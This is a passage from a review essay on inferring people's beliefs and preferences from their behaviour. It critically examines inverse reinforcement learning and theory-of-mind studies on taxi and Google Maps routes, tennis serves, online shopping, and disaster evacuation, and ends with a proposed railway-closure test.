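Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, induced false beliefs by giving teammates conflicting instructions. Teams of three could leave numbered markers outside rooms to show teammates what was inside. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody on the team knew that the instructions might differ. The observer had to infer which player had the swapped instructions.

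Their program infers this from the markers players leave and the victims they have recently seen. A player who sees a victim and then places marker 2 is probably using the majority's meanings. A player who places it where there are no victims is more likely to have the swapped meanings. The program also allows for the whole team having adopted one set of meanings.

Across 52 missions, the program identified the right player 65% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33%. On 12 further missions that human observers also judged, it was right only 41% of the time, or on about five missions. The human observers were right on about four. Soares and colleagues correctly describe the program as comparable to human observers, but the observers did no better than chance.

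The program often failed when players hardly used the markers or gave them a meaning of their own. One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear, which looked like evidence of the swapped instructions. The program also had an easier problem than most observers would, because it was given the subject of the false belief and the fact that exactly one player held it.

Even these labels may be wrong by the end of a mission. The experimenters knew which instructions each player had received, but players could talk to each other by voice, and a team that discovered the discrepancy would no longer have a false belief. The program did not use their conversations.

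The study was part of ASIST, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to develop AI helpers for teams. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises a series of ASIST studies because the helpers could complete their tasks, perhaps optimally, without any theory of mind. It recommends tasks in which people have different information and success requires reasoning about who knows what. This criticism is about helping the team, so it applies less to Soares and colleagues' test of identifying the misinformed player.

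Researchers can also ask players what they believe. For *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) recorded 100 games in which pairs of players combined blocks to make a target material. Each player had only part of the recipe, and they could communicate by text. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered questions about what had been made so far, who knew how to make what, and what each was making now. One player answered about their own situation and the other guessed that answer, so the first player's answer served as the label for the guess.

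Players agreed about 80% of the time on what had already been made, which they could often see. They agreed on what one of them was currently making only about 12% of the time at the start of a game, but over 60% of the time by the end. People taking part in the task could ask their partner questions, but still often failed to identify the partner's current goal. They tended to exchange fewer messages before a wrong guess than before a right one.

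These labels are closer to what players believe than labels calculated from their field of view. But asking players what a partner knows may prompt them to think about it for the first time. An average game also produced only about four sets of answers, whereas the ToMnet's agents could report their beliefs at every step.

### Steering to a remembered target

Animals can't say what they believe, so researchers infer their beliefs from how they act. In the firefly task, a target appears briefly in virtual reality, and the subject has to steer to where it was. Because the target is no longer visible, the subject must keep track of its own position using its assumptions about how fast the controls move it.

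Inverse rational control estimates these assumptions. It treats the subject as a POMDP planner that acts sensibly given its own, possibly wrong, model of the world, and looks for the model that best explains the subject's steering. This is more promising than inferring beliefs in an unrestricted setting, because the experimenter knows what the subject is trying to reach and can describe the subject's assumptions with a few numbers.

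Suppose the target is 6 metres away and the controls move the subject at 3 metres per second, but the subject thinks its speed is 2 metres per second. It will steer for three seconds and stop at 9 metres. An observer who knows the target's position can infer the mistaken speed from the overshoot, but a subject that judged the speed correctly and remembered the target as 9 metres away would stop at the same point.

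The 2019 study of inverse rational control used simulated agents, so the researchers could compare the estimated assumptions with the ones they had set. This comparison isn't possible with a living subject, whose true assumptions are unknown. Predicting the subject's steering on new trials would be a useful check, but both explanations above could pass it if the subject misjudged every distance by the same proportion. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need separate evidence of where the subject remembered the target to be, such as where it looked while steering.

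## Records of behaviour outside simulation

These methods can also infer preferences from real behaviour. Economists were doing this with records of real choices in the 1980s, before anyone used the term "inverse reinforcement learning", and one recent application of IRL learned from more than a hundred million real journeys. Far fewer studies infer beliefs from real behaviour. The most developed example here comes from professional tennis.

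### From taxi routes to the world's roads

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on the routes of real taxi drivers. According to Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the 2008 program learned to choose among a small set of candidate routes. Planning therefore takes little computation, but the program can't predict a route that is missing from the set. Barnes and colleagues rejected this approach because the roughly five routes that Google Maps suggests often don't include the one the driver took.

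Their program considers every possible route instead. Their MDP has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and an action is a turn from one stretch to the next. The observer is given each driver's destination and has to infer how drivers weigh travel time against factors such as distance, road surface and type of road.

The data came from people who had navigation switched on in Google Maps during a two-week period. Removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths left 110 million trips for training and 10 million from other dates for testing. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 stretches of road. Some drivers were presumably just following the app's directions, in which case their routes reveal less about their own preferences.

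Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would have to solve the soft Bellman equation on this network separately for each destination. To reduce the work, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. They also merged every stretch with only one exit into the next stretch and split up junctions with many exits. In a test, these changes to the map made training 2.7 times as fast.

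The standard calculation starts with a value for the destination alone and works outward by one stretch of road per pass, so a starting point 100 stretches away needs at least 100 passes. Barnes and colleagues first used Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast route-finding method, to calculate the value of the best route from every point. The later passes then only had to add the effect of the other routes. This made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

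Barnes and colleagues saved more time by changing the model of the driver. The modelled driver considers every way of continuing over the next ten stretches of road, then assumes the single best route from there on. The slow calculation over all the options is therefore needed only for those ten steps. Training was 70% faster than with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may also plan by considering nearby options fully and approximating the rest. Even with all these time savings, training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

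### What the 16–24% improvement measures

Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the program's best route exactly matched the driver's. For cars worldwide, a formula based on travel time, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of trips. The learned reward matched 49.6%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities.

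Exact matching is strict, since one different turn counts as a failure. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of stretches of road shared by the two routes as a percentage of all the stretches in either. For cars worldwide, overlap rose only from 69% to 72%.

The next table shows exact matches in the nine test cities for different kinds of reward function. All the learned rewards used the ten-stretch model of the driver.

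| How the program values a route | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate learned adjustment for every stretch | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus the separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

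Most of the improvement came from the separate adjustments, which account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Some of these adjustments have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers kept using the road, so the program learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a stretch that the map wrongly listed as drivable.

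The drivers in Nottingham were right about the gated road and the map was wrong, but the program recorded this difference as a preference, although liking the gate was not why the drivers took the road. The learned reward is useful for recommending routes as long as the gate stays open, but it would still favour the road if someone locked the gate. Similarly, an observer who thinks the woman likes the left road will expect her to keep taking it after the café has moved.

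The study also shows that routes reveal little about how people plan, since three models of how drivers decide were almost indistinguishable on 360,000 test routes. Barnes and colleagues compared their model with Bayesian IRL and maximum-entropy IRL, using equally detailed rewards. Their model beat the next-best method by about 0.2 percentage points for both cars and two-wheelers. They call these differences significant and argue that their test was conservative, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual 5% threshold.

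The reward functions describe the average driver in a region. They did worse in other regions, which suggests that local preferences differ. Barnes and colleagues propose learning rewards for individual people as a next step. For now, their program can predict which road most people would take to the café, but it can't account for the woman's own preferences.

### Predicting the response to a new tax

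Inferred preferences are most useful when there is no past behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has changed so little that past records can't directly show how Danes would behave if it were much lower.

*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) infers Danish consumers' preferences from nearly 39 million observations of how car ownership changed over time. It uses dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of IRL. The model includes several kinds of consumer because people differ in price sensitivity and in how much they value newer cars.

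We can use such preferences to predict how a household will respond to a tax cut. Suppose a household replaces its car with a new one in 12% of years, so the log-odds of buying are −2, and its choices among cars with different prices imply that every €1,000 off the price adds 0.1 to the log-odds. If a tax cut makes a new car €10,000 cheaper, the log-odds rise to −1, and the household buys in 27% of years.

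This calculation leaves out the used-car market. Cheaper new cars reduce the value of used ones, so the household would get less for its old car. Gillingham and colleagues therefore also calculated the prices at which the supply of each kind of car would match demand.

In simulations, Denmark could raise more total tax revenue by reducing the tax on new cars. Combining this reduction with a higher fuel tax would increase car ownership and overall welfare while reducing driving and carbon dioxide emissions. The average car would also be newer.

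Gillingham and colleagues estimate preferences from real choices but simulate the responses to the new taxes. They report that their model fits the ownership records well, which is reassuring, but two reward functions can fit the same records and still predict different behaviour in a new environment. Comparing the simulated responses with what people did after a real tax change would be a stronger test.

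### Assuming that people know the facts

Studies of this kind usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For example, if records show how often a ten-year-old car needs a major repair, the observer can use that frequency as every buyer's belief.

If the assumption is wrong, the observer will mistake false beliefs for preferences. Suppose a driver can take road A, which takes 10 minutes, or road B, which takes 12. Each minute subtracts half a point, β is 1, and she takes road B on 73% of days, so road B is worth 1 point more to her. Because the two extra minutes subtract 1 point, an observer who assumes that she knows the travel times will conclude that something else she likes about road B adds 2 points.

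She may simply think that road A takes 14 minutes and care only about time, which would fully explain her choices. Both explanations predict that she will take road B on 73% of days as long as nothing changes. But if she has this belief and someone tells her the true travel times, she would take road A on 73% of days, while the observer would expect her to keep favouring road B.

A recommendation system can work well despite such errors if people's beliefs stay the same. The errors matter more to anyone deciding whether to build a new road or just put up a sign. A study that assumes rational expectations also can't reveal false beliefs, however much data it has.

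The assumption seems most plausible for people such as professional tennis players, who make the same decision thousands of times, see the result at once and have a lot to gain from getting it right.

### What tennis servers seem to believe

In tennis, one player serves for a whole game, which ends when either player has won at least four points and leads by two. If the first serve of a point misses, the server gets a second. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to their right or at their body.

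In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used records from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers log professional matches shot by shot. Their main analysis covers ten server-receiver pairings on hard courts, involving Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic, Andy Murray, Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi. They fitted their models of the servers' decisions to between 1,050 and 2,372 serves per pairing.

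The researchers assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the server's choice of direction can reveal how likely the server thinks a serve is to land in, and how likely they think they are to win the point if it does. These chances can depend on whether it is a first or second serve, the side of the court, and where the server aimed previously.

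Anderson and colleagues first used a flexible statistical model to estimate how often serves in each direction landed in and won the point. They then estimated these chances again, looking for values that would explain the outcomes and also make the server's choices sensible. Where the second estimates differ from the first, they interpret the difference as a mistaken belief held by the server.

For example, suppose a server wins 70% of points when serving left and 60% when serving right, but serves equally often in both directions. A server who knew this and chose consistently would always serve left. To explain the even split, the observer has to assume that the server either has other reasons for serving right or thinks both directions are about equally good.

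The model adds random terms to the value of each direction to allow for other reasons for choosing it, but the estimated effect of these terms is small. In one version of the model, an advantage of one percentage point in the chance of winning would be enough to make Federer, serving to Nadal, choose the better of two directions about 86% of the time. Most of the mixing therefore has to come from beliefs that make the directions look almost equally good.

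### How far ahead the server plans

The researchers tried three assumptions about planning, in which the server aims to win the whole game, the current point or just the current serve. A server who thinks only about the current serve ignores the second serve allowed after a missed first.

If servers plan for the whole game, their choices imply that they are far too pessimistic about winning it. Nadal won 79% of his recorded service games against Federer, but his inferred beliefs imply an expected win rate of 64%. Agassi won 87% of his against Sampras, but his inferred beliefs imply 72%. If servers plan only for the current point, the inferred beliefs imply win rates of 81% for Nadal and 85% for Agassi, close to their actual rates.

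On a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, the model in which the server plans for the point did best in four pairings, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two pairings, a statistical description of the serves, with no theory of the server's reasoning, did better than all three. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers' main problem is incorrect beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, and that they respond to those beliefs quite well.

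The same serves can suggest either that Nadal badly underestimated his chances or that he judged them about right overall but was wrong about particular directions. Even when we know an agent's reward, we still need to know how it plans.

If the mistakes are real, they substantially reduce a player's chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Small advantages add up over a game, so a player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

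These gains assume that the receiver doesn't adapt. The researchers don't recommend the best strategy, because it always chooses the same direction in the same situation and a receiver would eventually learn to expect it. A server might also knowingly use a weaker direction now and then to remain unpredictable in later games. In the model, this would appear as a false belief, because the model covers only the current game. The researchers also calculated less predictable strategies that a receiver would find harder to detect but that still improved the servers' chances significantly.

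### Are the beliefs really false?

The argument that players hold false beliefs requires that some serve directions actually are better than others, but other researchers have found little sign of this. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Game theory predicts that when players mix their serves optimally, each direction wins equally often, and men's win rates were very close to this prediction.

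Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier studies pooled serves from different situations, which can hide differences between directions. Their model includes "muscle memory", meaning that the directions of the two previous first serves can affect what happens next. With this effect included, they rejected the hypothesis that serve directions had equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings, compared with only two without it.

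Muscle memory clearly helps to predict where players serve, but the evidence that it affects whether they win is much weaker. In eight of the ten pairings, the researchers could not reject the simpler explanation that previous serve directions make no difference to the outcome. In the other two, the p-values were just below 0.05. The researchers suggest that receivers may move to cancel out the effect.

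If previous directions don't affect the outcome, most of the evidence for unequal directions disappears. Servers who think the directions are equally good might then be right. The study is still a good example of how to infer beliefs from real behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the best players in the world hold false beliefs.

### Asking players where they aim

Another way to check such inferences is to ask the players. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, tried this with eight players from a university team. Each player pointed out the best places to aim in four parts of the court, and an assistant marked them with tape. The players then hit 567 serves at the marks while the researchers recorded where the balls landed.

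The serves often didn't centre on the crosses. In 57 of the 64 combinations of player, target and serve (eight players, four targets each, first and second serves), the player's stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of his serves. The researchers also calculated each player's best aiming points, given how widely his serves scattered. The actual centres were considerably nearer to these points than the stated targets were.

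The players may have aimed more cautiously than they said, or they may have aimed at the crosses and missed in a consistent direction. The landing spots fit both explanations. Either way, an observer who described a player's serving accurately could seem wrong when compared with what the player said. Self-reports are a useful check, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the observer or the player is mistaken.

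### Inferring the minds of web shoppers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, tried to infer people's mental states from their online shopping. They used the OPeRA dataset, which records the clicks, scrolling and searches of 46 people during Amazon sessions. The dataset also saves the pages, so an observer can see what a shopper chose and what else was on offer. The shoppers had also completed personality and attitude questionnaires and given interviews.

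A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the inference. For each of a shopper's actions, it listed the options on the page and suggested beliefs that could explain the choice. A selection step then reduced the hundreds or thousands of suggestions for each shopper to at most 50. The language model used these to write seven different personas, each describing a kind of person who might have behaved this way. To predict a questionnaire answer, the program averaged the answers the seven personas implied. Where the evidence was weak, it moved personality scores towards published population averages.

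The researchers use "belief" broadly, to include preferences, traits and intentions. For example, when a shopper chose one of eight versions of an air freshener, the program inferred that the shopper valued "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony", which is a preference. The study did not test beliefs about the world that could be false, such as Sally's belief about her marble.

Chen and colleagues did not check individual statements like this one. They tested the personas in four ways:

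| Test | Persona method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exact next action (15 shoppers) | 25.7% correct | 19.1% with no persona; 17.1% with a persona from interviews and surveys |
| Product categories in later sessions (27 shoppers) | F1 of 57% | 57% when the language model reasoned directly from the session records |
| Personality scores on a five-point scale (46 shoppers) | Average error of 0.76 | 0.84 using published population averages |
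| Answers about shopping attitudes (46 shoppers) | 77% accuracy | 72–73% using a single persona |

The next-action result looks strongest, but the interview-based personas are a weak baseline, since they did worse than no persona. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own personas describe specific shopping episodes, a format that may suit this task better. They describe holding sessions back only for the product-category test. If the personas for the next-action test included information from the sessions being predicted, the comparison would overstate the advantage of their personas.

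The program may have learned roughly what shoppers are like, but the personality result is weak evidence that it learned how one shopper differs from another. Giving every shopper the average score of the 46 shoppers would have produced an error of 0.66, lower than the program's 0.76, although a real observer would not know that average in advance. The correlation between the program's scores and the shoppers' own averaged 0.10 across the five traits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26.

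Using a single persona was worse, with larger errors than the population averages and scores that had a slightly negative correlation with the shoppers' own. Chen and colleagues think the language model relied on stereotypes, such as labelling every careful shopper an anxious introvert. Considering several explanations reduced this problem, as we would expect when the same behaviour can have many causes.

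### Learning from many people

Unlike the ToMnet, no observer in these studies was trained on many agents to interpret a new one. Barnes and colleagues pooled the drivers in each region, while Anderson and colleagues fitted each pairing of players separately. Sandholtz and colleagues came closer, because their statistical model used what the eight players had in common to improve its estimates for each one. But the shared information was about how widely serves scatter, not about what players want or believe.

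In the shopping study, Chen and colleagues argue that a language model has already learned from text what people tend to believe and how they make decisions, so it can suggest explanations for a new person's behaviour without further training. This prior knowledge plays a role similar to that of the ToMnet's weights, except that the language model was not trained to predict shoppers like these.

The studies also differ in what they had to assume and in how directly they could check their conclusions.

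| Study | Data | What the researchers inferred | Main assumptions | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | Taxi routes | Route preferences | Drivers know the roads | Predicting drivers' routes |
| Barnes and colleagues | 110 million training trips | The value of each stretch of road | Known destinations; drivers know the roads and travel times | Matching routes from other dates |
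| Gillingham and colleagues | Nearly 39 million observations of car ownership | Preferences for cars | Buyers' expectations match the facts | Fit to the ownership records; responses to new taxes only simulated |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1,050–2,372 serves per pairing | Beliefs about the chances of winning | Servers want to win the current game; receivers do not adapt | Comparison with actual results |
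| Sandholtz and colleagues | 567 serves by eight players | Where serves centre and where they should | Serves scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped pattern | Comparison with the players' stated targets |
| Chen and colleagues | Shopping sessions from 46 people | Preferences, traits and intentions | The language model's picture of people is accurate | Actions, product categories and questionnaires, but not individual statements |

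## Why simulation dominates and what transfer to people would require

The shopping study could check what people clicked on and how they answered questionnaires, but not what they had believed at the time. Researchers can look up what a simulated agent believes. They can also show the observer the whole scene, produce as many agents as it needs, list every goal and belief an agent might have, and make the test agents similar to the training agents. Observers have inferred real people's goals without most of these advantages. People's beliefs are harder to infer, mainly because they lack labels.

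### Labels for beliefs

Doering and colleagues argue that research on inferring mental states has to start in simulation. Records of real behaviour contain no labels for beliefs, and without labels we can't distinguish a network that has inferred a belief from one that has learned a pattern of behaviour that tends to accompany it. Suppose a network's output labelled "believes the café is closed" rises when a woman hasn't visited for two weeks. She may believe that the café is closed, or she may have given up coffee. If the output rises in both cases, it measures missed visits rather than her belief.

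Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) had already run into this problem in *HiVAE*. They simulated 100 people walking around a real campus, using a map with 3,185 points. Their network had three layers of internal variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. But they trained it only to predict destinations and reconstruct its input, so nothing made the "belief" layer represent beliefs.

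They suggest some substitutes for labels. Trips to the same destination should produce similar desire variables, intention variables should predict the next points on the route, and belief variables should predict observable features of the environment. But if those features include things the walker hasn't seen, the belief layer will learn what is true rather than what the walker believes, and it will be wrong whenever the walker has a false belief.

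The obvious alternative is to ask people. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how individuals reason, uses people's own statements to test whether a program can infer someone's position and how new evidence will change it. It sets the human ceiling by asking the same person again and measuring how well the two sets of answers agree. It doesn't use outside annotators for this because they can only give a third party's interpretation.

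This is a sensible standard, though a program could exceed it. Suppose someone has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but mistakenly gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a program that knows that opinion will match a single answer 90% of the time.

As with the Minecraft players, researchers can ask people about their goals and beliefs only occasionally, and the questions may change what people think about. Proxy labels avoid both problems. Doering and colleagues suggest grouping the places a person has visited by location and activity to list likely goals. For beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement of a service disruption. They expect this to be unreliable for any one person but potentially usable across many.

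In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) trained their program without belief labels and used self-reports as a check. They studied how residents in real disasters decided whether to look for information, wait, prepare or leave. The program starts with a list of possible beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", and learns how these beliefs change, how they affect one another and which actions they lead to.

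Without labels, the program could learn a belief backwards. If "my home is in danger" actually meant "my home is safe", and its effect on leaving were also reversed, every prediction would stay the same. The same problem arises with the woman who hates coffee and plans carefully to get it. Chen and colleagues prevent the reversal by using a language model to interpret the sentence and set the belief's direction.

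They report that the program predicted people's actions significantly better than earlier methods, and that the beliefs it inferred were consistent with human reasoning. They compared those beliefs with self-reports not used in training. This comparison is better evidence than accurate prediction alone, but it doesn't fully answer Doering and colleagues' objection. People close to a fire are more likely both to feel in danger and to leave, so a program that tracked only their distance from the fire would agree with many self-reports. A stricter test would compare people who received the same warnings at the same distance but reported different beliefs.

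The best available approach is probably to train on proxy labels, which are plentiful, and test on self-reports from a random sample. Simulation is still useful as a first test, because a method that can't recover beliefs in simulation, where researchers know every agent's beliefs, is unlikely to work on people.

### What the observer can see

Rabinowitz and colleagues defined the ToMnet's task so that the observer could have a limited view, but they never tested the network with one.

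To infer a person's beliefs, an observer needs to know what the world is like and which parts of it the person has seen. A phone's location record might show that a woman walked past the café but not whether she read the notice on its door. A camera in her glasses would show what was in front of her, but it would also film everyone she met. Chen and colleagues give their program written descriptions of what residents could observe. This is practical, but the program's inferences depend on how complete the descriptions are.

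An observer can partly make up for a limited view by treating what the person saw as uncertain. Suppose half the people who pass the notice read it. Someone who has read it has a 5% chance of setting out for the café the next day, and someone who hasn't has a 90% chance. If the woman sets out, the probability that she missed the notice rises from 50% to about 95%. An observer that assumed she had read it would need another explanation for her trip to a closed café.

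People make such inferences about things they can't see. Jara-Ettinger describes waiting in a coffee shop for a friend who doesn't arrive, then remembering that the shop has a second branch next to the friend's office. You infer that she is probably there, wondering where you are.

### Thirty-two million examples

Jara-Ettinger's figure of almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day comes from dividing the ToMnet's 32 million examples over an infant's first six months. An infant awake ten hours a day would have to watch about five episodes every second.

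The comparison is unfair to the ToMnet for two reasons. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose sensible-looking settings without tuning them systematically, so the network may have needed far fewer than the 32 million they used. The word "labelled" is also misleading, because the labels for goals were the agent's next move, the object it consumed and the squares it visited, all of which an observer could see. An infant who watches someone reach for a ball also sees what happens next. Only the experiment on reported beliefs needed labels from inside the agent.

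Infants also have a head start. Aru and colleagues list early biases towards faces, speech, hands, eyes and the way living things move. Researchers have found that even fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy prefer face-like patterns. The estimate includes everything the ToMnet learned from but leaves out whatever evolution has built into the infant.

In another way, the comparison makes the ToMnet look better than it should. The ToMnet learned about one kind of small maze, while infants learn from cluttered rooms and many kinds of people. Networks modelled on the ToMnet also failed the infant test in which a hand reaches for a toy that has moved, so training on 32 million examples probably didn't give the ToMnet the abilities of a six-month-old. The estimate illustrates how inefficiently the ToMnet learned, but we can't use it to work out how much data an observer of people would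 need.

Collecting enough trips would be feasible. The Google Maps study used 110 million trips but pooled the drivers, while the ToMnet needs several past episodes from each agent. If 10,000 volunteers recorded three trips a day for a year, they would produce about 11 million trips, with a history for each person. But if a false belief affected only one trip in a thousand, only about 11,000 trips would be informative about false beliefs, and nobody would know which ones.

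Other kinds of human data are more expensive or less relevant. Langley and colleagues note that projects such as UK Biobank have collected brain scans from thousands of people, but these don't directly measure theory of mind. They also describe a way to learn about preferences without watching anyone. For example, an unbroken vase on a table suggests that the people who live there care about not breaking it. An observer could learn more about people's goals this way, but little about their false beliefs.

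### Lists of goals and beliefs

A simulated agent can want or believe only what its designer has included. In Doering and colleagues' world of 24 places, an agent's only beliefs are about whether each place is open or closed. Even this small world allows 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of beliefs.

Jara-Ettinger suggests that people avoid this problem by assuming that others share most of their beliefs, and then considering only the differences that matter. An observer that allowed an agent to disagree with it about at most two of the 24 places would have only 301 combinations to consider: one with no disagreements, 24 with one and 276 with two. This would exclude an agent that disagreed about three places, but the observer could consider more disagreements if none of the 301 combinations explained the agent's behaviour.

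Desires are also hard to list. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither one alone. Jara-Ettinger proposes building complex desires out of simpler ones, so the observer needs a list of simple desires and rules for combining them rather than a list of every possible desire.

For people, researchers have taken lists of possible goals and beliefs from theory or asked language models to suggest them. Chen and colleagues start from psychological research on emergencies, which emphasises perceived threats to oneself, property and others. This is reasonable for a wildfire, but the list may not cover the motive of someone who stays behind to look for a cat.

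An observer should at least be able to notice when its list of possible goals is incomplete. Langley and colleagues describe a 2018 algorithm for a robot that learns from a person's physical corrections to its movements. If every correction seems irrelevant to the goals the robot is considering, the person probably cares about something that isn't on its list. An observer that only watches could similarly check whether all its explanations predict a person's actions badly.

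### Rules and planning

In a gridworld, a step to the left moves the agent one square left unless there is a wall. The designer knows every such rule and can give the agents as much practice as they need. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 agents by reinforcement learning, with over 100 million steps of practice.

Maps and timetables can replace some of these rules for people. The Google Maps study showed that planning over the world's roads is possible, but it did not model drivers' beliefs. Adding beliefs multiplies the computation. Chen and colleagues' program sums probabilities over every combination of beliefs, so ten yes-or-no beliefs produce 1,024 combinations and thirty produce more than a billion.

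Their program saves effort elsewhere by going straight from beliefs to actions without working out a plan. It also has no exact rules for how a disaster unfolds, so it uses a language model to describe what happens after each simulated action. This makes the method usable outside a gridworld, but a program that has learned only which beliefs usually precede leaving may not account for a closed bridge on the only road out. A planner with a road map could work out what someone would do in that case.

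### People who err, follow habits and change their minds

Most simulated agents in this literature make decisions in the same way. According to Jara-Ettinger, differences in how people think may be the greatest challenge for treating theory of mind as IRL. People forget things, become impatient and overlook solutions that later seem obvious. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may still make different reasonable choices, so an observer would have to learn how each person thinks as well as what they want.

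Some apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save effort. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews research that treats heuristics and biases as forms of bounded optimality, meaning that people do the best they can with limited time and mental resources. The woman walking to the café gets 7 points if it is open, 0 if she finds it closed and 6 if she goes straight to the other one. If there is a 2% chance that the first café is closed, looking up its opening hours raises her expected score from 6.86 to 6.98. She should look them up if the effort is worth less than 0.12 points to her, and otherwise follow her habit.

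An observer that accounted for the effort of thinking could therefore explain why she checks on a public holiday but not on an ordinary morning. An observer that assumed only Boltzmann rationality would have to treat one of the two as a random slip. But the effort of thinking is another unknown, and a flexible enough model of it could fit any behaviour.

When the observer isn't sure how capable someone is, it may be safer to underestimate their abilities. Langley and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal to do this deliberately. In the two-food example, the observer would assume a lower β and so draw weaker conclusions from each step.

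People also change their minds about what they want. Langley and colleagues model a person who is still learning which slot machine they prefer while a robot that can't see the winnings tries to help. Robots that allowed for the person's learning tended to do better, even when they were wrong about how the person learned, but the results were very sensitive to the details.

Doering and colleagues tested their campus network after changing the simulated walkers' preferences. They measured its predictions with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1 for one that treats all 3,185 points as equally likely. The network's score changed by about 0.03 at most. An inverse planner that relied on past preferences worsened from 0.39 to 1.41 with 95% of the path visible.

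This looks like robustness to changes of mind, but I would not rely on it.

 

The network treats all walkers alike, so a record of individual preferences could not have misled it. Its score was also almost the same with a quarter of the path visible (0.104) as with nearly all of it (0.102), although the later part of a path should help narrow down the destination. Something other than the route may have revealed the destination.

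### Test agents like the training agents

Making a simulated world realistic doesn't make the agents in it more like people. The campus map was real, but the walkers always took the shortest route, and the test trips came from the same 100 walkers as the training trips.

Researchers could make the test harder by training an observer on some people and testing it on others, preferably in another city. They could also train it on more varied simulated agents, including some that forget, plan only one step ahead or repeat yesterday's route. In the cooking game, agents trained with varied artificial partners played better with people than agents trained with an imitation of human play.

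Variety in the training agents helps because an observer can recognise a rare kind of agent but not one to which it assigns zero probability. Suppose 1% of the training agents are creatures of habit, and each action a new agent takes is five times as likely if the agent is a creature of habit as if it is not. After four actions, the probability that the agent is a creature of habit is 86%. If the training population had contained none, an ideal observer's estimate would still be zero.

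Aru and colleagues recommend going further and training agents in open-ended environments, where they face many tasks and have to cooperate and compete. They give XLand as an example, but say nobody knows whether its agents developed anything like theory of mind. Only a test on people can show whether a training population was varied enough.

### A station closes

Doering and colleagues propose using disruptions with known announcement times in place of belief labels. Suppose a fault closes a railway station at 7:30 on Monday morning, and the operator announces the closure at 8:00. For that half hour, travellers wrongly believe that the station is open. If the station reopens at 6:00 on Thursday but the operator doesn't announce this until noon, many wrongly believe for those six hours that it is still closed.

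The researchers fit the observer to volunteers' earlier trips and finalize its predictions before looking at what happened. They count travellers as rerouting only if they leave the usual path before the entrance comes into view, because anyone who reaches a closed entrance has to go somewhere else.

Suppose travellers avoid their usual station on 5% of ordinary days and on 90% of days when they believe it is closed. Earlier disruptions and surveys suggest that 80% of people who receive the operator's alerts hear about a closure soon after it is announced, compared with 20% of people who don't. Someone with alerts then has a 73% chance of avoiding the station (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5%), and someone without them has a 22% chance.

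The table compares these predictions with those of two simple predictors that don't model beliefs. One uses only the traveller's habits, and the other assumes that everyone responds to the true state of the station.

| Traveller leaves home | Station | Habit only | True state only | Observer with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7:45 | Closed | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Monday 9:00, receives alerts | Closed | 5% | 90% | 73% |
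| Monday 9:00, no alerts | Closed | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Tuesday, no alerts, found the entrance closed on Monday | Closed | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Tuesday, no alerts, stayed at home on Monday | Closed | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Thursday 7:45, had heard about the closure but not the reopening | Open | 5% | 5% | 90% |

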